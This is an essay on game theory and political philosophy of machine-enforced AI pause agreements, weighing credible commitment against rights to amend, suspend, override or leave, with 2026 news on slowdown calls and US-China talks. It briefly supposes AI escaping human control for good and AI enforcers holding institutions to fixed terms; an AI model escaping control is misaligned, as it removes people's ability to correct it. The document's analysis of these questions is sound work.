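# Credible Commitment and the Human Right to Revise in Machine-Enforced Agreements

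## Races, promises and machines that enforce agreements

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states hurry to build more capable artificial intelligence because each fears what a rival would do with a lead. Developers who are afraid of falling behind test less and release sooner than they otherwise would. Two rivals may both prefer to slow down or stop, but carry on because neither can be sure that the other would keep to an agreement. One proposed solution is to have machines enforce the agreement. Engineers might build computer chips that block any training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above an agreed size, or AI agents that obey their government except when told to break a treaty. Whether that is a good idea depends on how much such machinery adds to an ordinary promise, and on what people could still change once it was running.

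### Why a promise to pause fails

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to pause AI development or race. The numbers below stand for how good each outcome is for each side, all things considered.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A and B are both better off if they both pause, which gives each 3, than if they both race, which gives each 1. But even if they promise each other to pause, each still gains 1 by racing, whatever the other does. If B keeps its promise, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1.

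More trust would not fix this. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B pausing. Pausing is then worth 3*q* to A, while racing is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*, so racing is better by 1 whatever *q* is. Even if A is certain that B will pause, A does better by racing, and B can work that out. The promise fails because it doesn't change what either side will want to do when the time comes.

A promise is *credible* when the other side believes it because keeping it will be the promiser's best or only option when the time comes. The usual way to make a promise credible is a *commitment*, a step taken now that removes or penalizes a later choice. In the example, a device that took 2 from any side that raced would be enough. Racing against a paused rival would then bring 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from pausing, and racing against a racing rival would bring −1, which is less than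 the 0 from pausing. Any penalty above 1 would work, as long as the device actually imposes it.

These numbers assume that winning alone is tempting, which one can reasonably reject. Somebody who expects the winner to lose control of what it has built might value that outcome at 2 instead of 4. Racing is then worth 1 + *q*, and A should pause whenever it thinks B more likely than not to pause too. Shared evidence, inspections and a hotline could then provide enough reassurance to end the race without a machine forcing anybody to stop. The case for binding machinery therefore depends on how strongly one believes that leaders will keep wanting to win alone.

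### The commitment problem

Political scientists worked out the general form of this difficulty while studying war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is costly and there ought therefore to be some settlement that both sides would prefer. He found the textbook answer, that no authority stands above states to stop them, incomplete because it doesn't explain why they fail to find that settlement. He gave two main reasons. States have private information about their own strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. They also face *commitment problems*, in which a bargain that both prefer is out of reach because at least one of them would have an incentive to break it.

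*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a small model to show that, when war is destructive, there is a settlement that leaves neither state worse off than war. Two states dispute a territory worth 1. One would win a war with probability *p*, and war destroys a fraction *d* of the territory's value, so fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to that state. If its opponent offers exactly that much and keeps the rest, the opponent gets *d* more than it would expect from war. With *p* at 0.6 and *d* at 0.2, the offer is 0.48, and the opponent keeps 0.52 instead of the 0.32 it would expect from war. Powell argued that such a settlement exists even when the parties cannot divide the prize, but that they lack a way to bind themselves to it.

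A commitment problem arises when power is about to shift. A state that is strong for now will hold back only if its weaker rival promises it a share of the future as well as the present. Once the rival has grown strong, it will want to break that promise, and Powell concluded that this is certain if the shift is large and rapid enough. The stronger state foresees this, so it uses its power while it still can.

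In a hypothetical example, two states, A and B, divide a pie worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A would win a war now with probability 0.8, and war would destroy a tenth of both pies, so fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44 to A and 0.36 to B. Both would do better with a deal that gave A 1.5 and B 0.5. But even if A took all of this year's pie, B would have to hand over half of next year's, and by then B will be the one with a 0.8 chance of winning. A could then get only 0.18 by fighting, so B will hand over no more than that. A can therefore expect at most 1.18 from peace, which is less than the 1.44 it expects from war, so it fights.

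An obvious objection to the running example is that rivals choose more than once. A side that breaks a pause in March faces a racing rival in April, so it gives up a long run of 3s for a single 4 and then a string of 1s. In ordinary dealings, that prospect restrains people well enough. It restrains them less if the side that breaks the pause could get so far ahead that its rival's response no longer matters. Such a lead would be the large, rapid shift of power that Powell described. Whether AI would produce one is an open question. If it would not, repeated dealing might provide much of the restraint that people want from machines.

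Private information also matters here, but it calls for a different remedy. Each side knows more about its own laboratories than its rival does, and inspectors can narrow that gap. If they find a breach, someone must still decide to punish it, and can reconsider that decision just as a side can reconsider its original promise.

### Handing the enforcement to machines

Two companies in the same country can sign a contract and rely on a court to enforce it. States have no such court above them, and Fearon attributed failed bargains between them to their inability to write enforceable contracts. A *machine-enforced agreement* is meant to address this problem by having software, hardware or AI systems apply its terms without a fresh human decision each time. The *enforcer* is the machine or set of machines that applies the terms. It could be a lock inside a chip, a program that watches data centres,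 or a population of AI agents with the treaty built into their behaviour.

The most important part of that definition is "without a fresh human decision". A chip that stops computing when a training run passes the limit is an enforcer, but a camera that sends pictures to an inspector is not, because a person must still decide what to do about them. Under an ordinary treaty with penalties, a president or minister has to decide to impose them when the time comes, and may prefer not to for the sake of trade or an election. The enforcer removes that choice in advance. It relies on an idea made famous by the economist Thomas Schelling, that giving up an option can make a promise believable.

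But the people who give up the option may come to want it back. A *revision right* is a power to amend, suspend, override or leave an agreement. Take a pause under which chips in both countries refuse training runs above an agreed size:

- To *amend* is to change the terms from then on. The parties lower the limit, say, because better methods have made smaller runs dangerous.
- To *suspend* is to switch the terms off for a time, after which they come back. The parties lift the limit for sixty days so that health ministries can train a model during an epidemic.
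- To *override* is to set aside one decision of the enforcer while the terms stand. The chips mistake a weather model for a forbidden run, and an official lets it through.
- To *leave* is to end one's own obligations altogether. The chips at home go back to running whatever their owner likes.

Such a power is a right of *unilateral revision* if one party can use it alone, and of *joint revision* if the parties must use it together. If A can suspend the pause by itself, immediately and without penalty, then A can race whenever it wants, and B has no more reason to rely on the agreement than on the bare promise. Requiring B's consent removes that danger but lets B refuse to correct a mistake that hurts only A.

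Making an agreement harder to revise lets each side trust the other more to keep it, but it also limits what people can do when the agreement turns out to be wrong.

### Slowdown calls, a White House pledge and US-China talks in 2026

Over the weekend of 12 September 2026, leaders of several large AI companies publicly called for slower development of the most capable, or "frontier", systems. They included the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) explained that the calls came then because AI models were helping researchers build better models ever faster while safety measures kept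 failing, and most developers would have liked to catch up on safety first. In terms of the example, they said they preferred 3 to 1.

Leicht argued that the companies would then need a common standard for what counts as a paced project. It is not obvious whether that standard should be based on what models can do, how much computing power goes into them, or how a company splits its resources between running current systems and developing new ones. The companies would also need a way to check compliance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested embedded evaluators, independent outsiders with access to a company's internal models, logs and communications. Finally, the government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination and write the industry's consensus into rules, so that nobody could defect. Leicht considered this last step necessary because almost as much risk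 remains if one major developer stays out. Singer added that the science of verification is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

Neither government took up the idea. President Donald Trump indicated that he was not interested, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer attributed the Chinese reaction to geopolitics and thought it could change once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That change would amount to lowering the 4 in the table. This is the most hopeful reading of the episode because it requires no enforcer, but it depends on the evidence arriving before the damage occurs.

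On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a one-page document at the White House. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the document, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has four points, centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, which some reports call SpaceX and others xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed oversight by company boards among the terms. None of these accounts mentions a limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

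Trump called the document "morally binding", but according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), it states no consequences for a company that ignores it and describes no means of enforcement. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, answered that security laws would punish negligent companies, and safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the harm. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of to the companies' own leaders. The agreement is very close to the bare promise in the example, although a signatory that breaks its word might lose some reputation, which could conceivably matter a good deal before an election or a share sale.

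At a summit in Beijing in May, US and Chinese delegations discussed AI guardrails and planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors away from the most powerful models, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). When President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. The reporting channel helps with Fearon's problem of private information if both governments use it honestly, but it does not bind them to keep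 an agreement.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said this had nothing to do with competition, in which he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military pledge would work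 in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

As of early December 2026, the two countries have no agreement to slow down, let alone one that machines enforce. The Shenzhen pledge, though it commits them to little, is also hard to reconcile with such enforcement. Shutting down a data centre is not a military strike, but governments that insist on a human decision before an attack will probably want one before an automated shutdown too, and an official who can stop the enforcer from acting holds an override.

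## How giving up options makes a promise believable

As a graduate student, Thomas Schelling read some reviews of a book on game theory, though not the book itself, and got the idea that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations in Europe and Washington. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he continually saw the idea at work there.

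Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, used the sale of a house to explain how giving up options makes a promise believable. The buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. The seller therefore has no reason to believe him when he insists that $16,000 is his limit. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, he can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

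The bet makes some of the buyer's choices worse and none better, but it helps him because of how the seller responds. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) described commitments, threats and promises in general as ways for a player to visibly and irreversibly lower some of its own payoffs. In an AI pause, each side would lower its own payoff from racing so that the other could safely stop.

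The buyer used the technique to get a better price at the seller's expense. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, noted that credible commitments between future AI systems could stabilise agreements that benefit everybody, but could also make threats more effective. Similarly, a state that can bind itself to a pause can probably also bind itself to carrying out an ultimatum.

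### Threats and promises

In Schelling's sense, someone makes a threat when they say they will respond to the other side's misbehaviour by doing something they would rather not do. A householder who says he will call the police on a trespasser is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, and the trespasser may doubt it.

A promise is a commitment to the other side, and an agreement needs one whenever someone still has an incentive to cheat. Schelling pointed out that companies have a legal "right" to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but few people would lend money to a company they could not take to court.

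A successful promise is a burden to whoever made it, because they then have to keep it, while a threat becomes a burden when it fails and has to be carried out. Promises and threats also differ in who can safely cancel them. If B releases A from its promise not to race, B gives up its own protection and A has deceived nobody. But a penalty for A's racing is useless if A can cancel it. An agreement to pause contains both a promise not to race and a threat against whoever does, so a right to revise that is harmless for the promise may make the threat useless.

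A threat also needs a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. "One more step and I shoot" won't stop someone who expects to be shot either way. A side has less reason to comply if it thinks the enforcer might shut down its data centres anyway.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished deterrence, which is meant to keep someone from starting something, from what he called compellence, which is meant to make someone act. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, and the side making it often has to start inflicting the punishment before the other side gives way. Schelling thought that stopping an activity already under way was closer to compellence. AI companies are already racing, so getting them to stop should be harder than keeping them stopped, because the parties to a pause would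 first have to settle when everyone must stop and what counts as having stopped.

### Why the other side has to see it

A commitment can't influence somebody who doesn't know about it. A parent's threat to give a crying child something to cry about fails if the child is crying too loudly to hear it. The other side also needs evidence, because anybody can claim to have no choice. Schelling observed that one can post a signed cheque, but cannot show over the telephone that the signature is genuine. He explained the secret ballot in the same way. Because voters cannot prove how they voted, they cannot sell their votes, and nobody gains by threatening them. He also cited the physicist Leo Szilard's suggestion that a country might want to protect foreign spies from prosecution, since the enemy might believe only its own spies' reports that no surprise attack was coming.

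In a machine-enforced pause, B would need evidence that the locks on A's chips work and that A has no hidden chips without locks. An AI system could be harder to verify than a lock. Leskelä wrote that early discussions of AI safety often imagined AI systems reading each other's source code, but that systems built by current methods may be as opaque to each other as human brains. If so, a crude enforcer that both sides can inspect may bind them more credibly than a sophisticated one that neither understands.

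### Burning bridges

An army that might retreat across a bridge invites its enemy to keep advancing. If it burns the bridge, the enemy has to decide whether to attack people who can only fight. Schelling gave the example of Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Nationalist China, who moved many of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, from which they could hardly have escaped under fire. Similarly, the 12,000 Allied soldiers in West Berlin could not have defeated the Soviet army, but their deaths in an attack would have made it impossible for their governments to stay out. In both cases the enemy had what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid fighting.

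Destroying an option can support an agreement as well as a defence. Schelling suggested that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. Rivals in AI could similarly dismantle the data centres they would otherwise use to race. Their agreement would then need no enforcer, but people would also lose the machines' other uses, and the commitment would last only as long as it takes to rebuild.

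### Staking reputation

A government can also pledge its reputation, so that backing down would damage its later dealings. Schelling stressed that this requires publicity, because others must know what the government said and what it then did. A union that bargains with many employers can plausibly refuse a concession to one by saying that the rest would demand it too, but an employer with a single factory and a single union cannot make that argument.

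In 1955 the US Congress passed a resolution about defending Formosa (Taiwan). Schelling read it mainly as a ceremony that gave the United States an obligation, in front of the Chinese and Soviet governments, that it could not abandon without a severe loss of prestige. He added that such resolutions would carry less weight if Congress passed one for every small territory.

The companies that signed September's "morally binding" commitments at the White House staked their reputations in this way, but the terms are so loose that it may be hard to show that any company broke them. Reputation, like the prospect of repeated dealings, also does little to restrain a state that expects AI to put it permanently ahead, and such a state is the most tempted to break a pause.

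### Handing the decision to an agent with no discretion

Suppose the house buyer is an agent for a company whose directors have authorised him to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. He can then truthfully say that he cannot pay more. In Schelling's account, the seller must be able to see both the instructions and how hard they are to change. By the same principle, a robber gains nothing by threatening someone who cannot open the door, so bank vaults have time locks and lorries carry signs stating that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock.

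Agents can also have different incentives from the people they act for. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than a motorist can, because it has a reputation to maintain for future accidents. Schelling noted that it may even be rational to choose an irrational agent, and gave the example of extortionists who use sadists to collect.

Two military orders came close to machine enforcement by telling soldiers in advance to ignore any order not to fight. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop issued in the government's name as false. In April 1940 every Swiss soldier received an order to regard any instruction not to fight as enemy propaganda. Schelling thought the main purposes were discipline and morale, but such orders might also deter an invader. He warned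 that they could be quite dangerous. An officer who followed the Norwegian directive would disregard a forged surrender, but also a real order from his own government, even if it had a good reason to stop.

Machine-enforced agreements extend this method. Software can follow a rule without fear, sympathy or ambition, and without checking whether the rule still makes sense. The extreme case is the Doomsday Machine, an imaginary device that would automatically answer an attack by destroying everybody.

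### Splitting a large promise into small steps

Schelling's last device doesn't require anyone to give up control. Two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks being cheated, so neither pays. If they instead take turns giving a small amount, each can stop as soon as the other does, and neither ever risks more than one instalment. Two AI rivals that wanted to retire 100,000 chips each could do so 1,000 at a time, and neither would ever risk more than 1,000 chips.

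Schelling thought that small agreements would also show each side that the other understood the value of being trusted. But whoever makes the last payment has no later one to protect, so may keep the money, and the other party can foresee this and stop one step earlier. If both reason this way back to the first payment, neither starts. In practice, many such exchanges probably start anyway because the stakes are small and the parties may do other business together. But the parties cannot divide a breakout into instalments if it gives a decisive lead in one leap.

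Small steps can also help someone cheat. Schelling described a child told not to go in the water. The child dips its feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and never does anything that seems worth a fuss. A laboratory could exceed a limit on training runs in the same way, 1% at a time. Schelling's answer was to threaten a small punishment for each small violation, because people believe such a threat more readily than a threat of one enormous punishment.

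### Leaving a way out

Schelling called an escape hatch both an asset and an embarrassment for the side making a threat. That side can call off the threat if it discovers that it misjudged its opponent or demanded something impossible. But if the opponent knows about the way out, he can hope that the threatener will use it first.

Vague terms also provide a way out. The Western powers had a tightly defined commitment to West Berlin, and the Soviets never dared to cross its border. Their commitment to the city as a whole was much looser, so when the Berlin Wall went up, the Western powers chose the interpretation that did not require them to fight. Schelling concluded that a side that wants to be believed should leave itself as little discretion as possible, and that the terms may have to refer to something visible even if it is not what matters most. A law might punish carrying a weapon because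 carrying one is easier to observe than intending to use it. Similarly, an agreement might limit the size of training runs because inspectors can measure size more easily than danger, but the limit will stop some harmless runs and allow some dangerous ones.

He also wrote that commitments would be worthless if governments could undo them by declaration. This still leaves room for a revision right if exit is slow or expensive, because he went on to say that such commitments are meant to be hard to get out of *on short notice*.

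### When both sides commit at once

If giving up options helps one side, the other can do it too. Schelling imagined a buyer and a seller bargaining by post in a society where everybody treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The buyer signs a letter swearing to pay no more than $16,000. Before it arrives, the seller signs one swearing to take no less than $19,000. There is no sale, although both might have been happy with $17,500.

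Governments competing in AI could also make incompatible commitments. One might programme its enforcer to lift a pause unless foreign inspectors arrive by June, while the other has bound itself by law never to admit them. The race would then resume even if both governments would have accepted remote monitoring. Schelling noted that both sides in such a conflict want to undo their commitments, but may still fail to, because each way of undoing them favours one side or the other. Fear of such a conflict may deter people from making commitments at all. It is also a reason to negotiate the terms before switching on automated enforcement.

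### The test a threat has to pass

Suppose A and B have paused and A is considering a breakout, a secret or sudden return to racing while B still holds back. B would discover the breakout too late to catch up, but has threatened an embargo that would lower each side's payoff by 2. As before, each side gets 3 from the pause. If A races alone, A gets 4 and B gets 0. If B then imposes the embargo, A gets 2 and B gets −2.

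If A believed the threat, it would keep the pause, since 3 is better than 2. But once A has broken out, B gets 0 by doing nothing and −2 by carrying out the threat, so it will do nothing. A foresees this and breaks out.

The threat would pass game theory's ordinary test, *Nash equilibrium*, which requires only that neither side could do better by changing its plan while the other's plan stayed the same. If B plans an embargo, A's best plan is to pause, and if A pauses, B loses nothing by threatening. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, now called *subgame perfection*. The two sides' plans must form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that could stand as a game of its own, including parts they never expect to reach. In a simple case like this one, applying this test means starting with the last decision, working out what the person making it would want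 to do, and reasoning backwards. Schelling had described much the same procedure in 1960, and had written in 1956 that a threat is ineffective unless the threatener can show that he would have an incentive to carry it out.

B can pass Selten's test by changing the last decision it faces. If it binds itself to forfeit 3 for failing to impose the embargo after a breakout, doing nothing will give it −3 and imposing the embargo −2, so it will impose the embargo. It could also hand the embargo over to an enforcer that it cannot stop. Either way, A would get only 2 by breaking out, so it keeps the pause, and B never has to forfeit anything or bear the losses from an embargo.

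### A fine on racing

The parties could instead penalise racing directly, as the device in the original example did by taking 2 from any side that raced. With a fine of any size *f*, the payoffs become:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 − *f* |
| A races | A gets 4 − *f*, B gets 0 | A gets 1 − *f*, B gets 1 − *f* |

The fine *f* lowers what A gains by racing from 1 to 1 − *f*, whatever B does, so any fine above 1 makes pausing the better choice. The same holds for B, so both pause and each gets 3. They don't need to trust each other as long as they both trust the device.

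A fine below 1 is worse than no fine because both sides still race and then lose the fine as well. With a fine of 0.5, each ends up with 0.5 instead of 1. Schelling made the same point about his own examples, in which a penalty too small to change a player's choice was simply a loss.

The device also has to catch offenders. If it detects only a quarter of them, the average fine is *f*/4, so *f* must be above 4. B also does not know for certain how much A wants to win. If A values winning alone at 10, the fine must be above 7. Schelling doubted that governments could reliably learn such things about each other, even when the government with the secret wanted to reveal it.

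One response is to make the fine enormous. In 1956 Schelling wrote that a deterrent threat cannot be too large as long as people believe it, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. In 1960 he allowed for misjudgement and failed communication, and concluded that the threatener should then prefer the smallest threat that still deters. There is a similar reason to limit the fine when the enforcer makes mistakes. If it wrongly fines a pausing side one time in twenty, a fine of 2 lowers that side's average payoff by 0.1. A fine of 40 lowers it by 2, which leaves the pause worth only 1, no more than racing was worth without an agreement.

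### Who could cancel the fine

All of this assumes that the fine is still in force when somebody races. Suppose A can switch off the device at a cost *c*. If it races, it will pay the smaller of *c* and the fine *f*, so a fine of 100 with a switch that costs 0.5 to use deters no better than a fine of 0.5. The pause holds only if both *c* and *f* are above 1. The requirement on *c* applies only to powers that would let A race. An override that could only release a wrongly blocked weather model would not reduce what A pays for racing.

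B could instead hold the switch that cancels A's fine. B would have no reason to use it before a breakout, since B gets 3 from the pause and 0 if A races alone. After a breakout, B might agree to drop a punishment that was hurting both sides. Any penalty that the parties can cancel together has this weakness.

Giving the switch to a neutral outsider only partly solves the problem, because A can pay the outsider to use it. In the house example, Schelling noted that the seller could offer the third person a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. If the third person refuses, the seller will sell at $16,000 and the third person will collect nothing. Similarly, the outsider earns nothing from the fine while A pauses. If A pays 0.5 to have the fine cancelled, the outsider gains 0.5 and A gets 3.5 by racing alone, instead of 3. B loses everything it had from the pause. Schelling suggested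 making bets with so many people that nobody could afford to bring them all into the negotiation. He also imagined institutions whose business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

The engineers who update the software can still take bribes or follow orders. If A's government employs them, *c* may be very small, because the government can order them to switch the device off.

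## What people lose when an agreement cannot be changed

The parties to a pause may have agreed to the wrong thing. They may also be binding people who never agreed to anything, or building machinery that somebody will use to make threats. Each possibility is a separate argument for keeping a right to revise, and one can accept any of them while rejecting the others. If the only danger were that somebody would break the pause, the parties should put the switch beyond everybody's reach.

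### Finding out that the pause was a mistake

Suppose A and B both put the chance that advanced AI is dangerous at 0.8. If it is dangerous, the pause is worth 3 to each of them, as before. If it isn't, the pause is worth -6 to each, for example because people die of diseases that AI would have cured. Racing is worth 1 to each on average.

If nobody can lift the pause, it is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 to each side. If the parties can lift it when they learn that it was a mistake, early enough to end up with 0 instead of −6, it is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4. The right to revise therefore doubles the pause's value.

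Economists call a gain of this kind *option value*. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of wild land. Developers can still build on a forest next year, but nobody can restore it once they have built. If people may learn more about the forest's value in the meantime, leaving it alone is worth something extra, even to someone who doesn't mind risk. The OECD calls this extra "quasi-option value" and describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

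An irrevocable pause can also be worse than no pause. If a mistake causes a loss of *m*, the irrevocable pause is worth 2.4 − 0.2*m*, which falls below 1, the value of racing, once *m* is above 7. At a loss of 10 it is worth only 0.4, so both sides would rather race, while a revisable pause would still be worth 2.4. Elster's *Ulises revisitado* gives a similar example from Norway, where drug users could once enter a treatment that they could not leave for three weeks. Someone who expected urgent trouble at work might refuse to enter, knowing that the staff would ignore even a genuine plea for an exception. Likewise, if campaigners insist on a permanent pause, the two sides may reject it and race.

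The figure of 2.4 assumes that the parties will discover the mistake. If the chance of discovering it is only one in four, the revisable pause is worth 1.5, and if there is no chance, the right to revise adds nothing. A pause on large training runs would stop some of the experiments that could show whether such runs are dangerous.

More importantly, a side can get 2.4 only if the other side still trusts the deal. A side that wants to race will say it has discovered that the pause was a mistake, whether or not it has. Suppose an irrevocable pause is certain to hold, while a revisable one holds with probability *t*. If both sides go back to racing when the revisable pause fails, it is worth 2.4*t* + (1 − *t*), which is more than 1.2 if *t* is above 1/7. But if it fails through a breakout that leaves the honest side with 0, it is worth only 2.4*t* to that side, and *t* must be above 1/2 for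 it to be worth more than 1.2.

Arrow and Fisher's argument can also support a pause, since racing may be the irreversible choice. If AI could escape human control for good, pausing is like leaving the forest untouched. That is a strong reason to pause, but not to make the pause permanent, because a pause that people can lift keeps both options open. A permanent pause makes sense if they are likely to lift it wrongly and the result would be terrible. If lifting a needed pause left each side with 1, a permanent pause would be better only if they did so more than three-quarters of the time. If it left them with −10, about one time in nine would be enough.

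### Whether one generation may bind the next

People who never signed the agreement may be the ones who discover the mistake. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He answered that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but may not burden it for their successors. He calculated from a French table of deaths that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that no public debt, law or constitution could rightfully bind people for longer.

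Jefferson argued that being able to repeal a law is not equivalent to having it expire, because the people cannot all assemble, their representatives may be corrupt, and factions can block a proposal that most people want. A law that expires needs fresh support to continue, while the beneficiaries of a permanent law only have to block its repeal. Similarly, if a pause lasts until both governments agree to change it, either government can keep the old terms by doing nothing. The obstacles to change could grow if AI systems held an institution to its founding terms for centuries, or if people gradually lost the influence needed to revise those terms.

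According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, Madison replied that the living owe the dead something for the improvements they inherit. If a pause prevented a catastrophe, later generations would have benefited from it, but they could be grateful for the pause and still think its limit on training runs had become too low.

American constitutional law is partly consistent with Jefferson's view. One legislature may not bind its successors, a principle that *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) describes and criticises. Congress could therefore pass a law to pause AI but could not prevent the next Congress from repealing it. However, if a lock in the chips also enforced the pause, the repeal might have no practical effect.

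### Ulysses and the mast

Defenders of constitutions that are hard to change often compare them with Ulysses. In Homer's story, he wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), by the political theorist Jon Elster, quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who used the comparison to explain why judges should disobey a king who orders them to break established law.

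In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. Their choice is easy because they know in advance that the song will rob him of his judgement. Suppose a government orders an enforcer in 2027 to maintain a pause, then orders it in 2035 to lift the pause. The government may have changed its order because it cannot resist the chance to win, or because it has learned from eight more years of research.

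The political theorist Stephen Holmes defended constitutional precommitment by arguing that people cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide, as Kis (2009) explained in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*. If they could reopen the procedure all the time, they would never reach the substance. Rules that are hard to change can therefore help later generations make collective decisions they otherwise could not. This defense does not assume that later citizens would become irrational. In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, Holmes (2012) added that governments bind themselves to repay loans partly because lenders then charge them less.

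The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that settling on a procedure is different from ruling out a decision. Majority voting leaves every policy open, while Ulysses makes one act impossible. If Waldron is right, Holmes's argument supports fixed rules for amending an AI treaty much better than it supports a fixed limit on training runs. *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* similarly argues that entrenching economic policy is more problematic than entrenching the democratic process and individual rights. Supporters of a permanent limit could answer that it also protects the democratic process, because uncontrolled AI would end democratic government. How convincing that answer is depends on how likely one thinks such a loss of control is.

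Waldron's main objection was that people disagree in good faith. A later majority that rejects an earlier decision has usually just come to a different view, so there is no reason to treat the earlier majority as the sane Ulysses. A delay before the vote would deal with a brief panic. Winning a fair vote does not justify binding later majorities either. González-Ricoy (2013) explains in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* that, for Waldron, people can democratically adopt a policy that is itself undemocratic.

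He also pointed out that the crew followed an exact instruction, whereas judges have to interpret abstract principles. A chip that blocks any training run above a fixed size is like the crew, and in this respect it is better than a court, because its owners know what they have ordered. AI agents that decide whether a new kind of training breaches the spirit of a treaty are more like judges, so people bound by their rulings are not simply obeying their own earlier decision.

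Kis replied that people can have good reason to bind themselves even if everybody stays rational and public-spirited. They only need to think that one way of deciding is more likely than another to give the right answer. He added that Waldron's objections would also count against elected parliaments, whose members may disagree with most voters and are supposed to use their own judgement. Two governments could reasonably expect a joint review of several months to judge a pause better than either government would alone in a week when it thought it could win. This is a good argument for making a pause slow to undo, but it doesn't support making it impossible to undo.

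### Elster's second thoughts

Elster did much to popularise the comparison with Ulysses, but later decided he had taken it too seriously. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to his book, he credited the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that societies use constitutions mainly to bind themselves.

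Elster gave an example from the French Revolution. After Louis XVI gathered troops around the constituent assembly at Versailles in 1789, the constitution of 1791 forbade him to bring soldiers within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king had no part in making this rule, so the assembly was binding him rather than itself. Elster also imagined a 51% majority that expects to become a minority, and so writes its view of property into a constitution that only a 67% majority can amend. The companies or states that lead in AI could do much the same by agreeing to a pause that kept everybody else behind them.

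In Elster's view, part of an individual can plan ahead and restrain the rest, but no group has an inherent right to speak for a society's long-term interest. He still saw a use for precommitment. Hungary's constituent assembly deliberately restricted itself in 1989–90 by creating a court that could strike down parliament's laws. Elster thought the best reason for such restrictions was stability, because people plan further ahead when they can rely on the rules. Both rivals would need that stability before they sent their engineers to other work.

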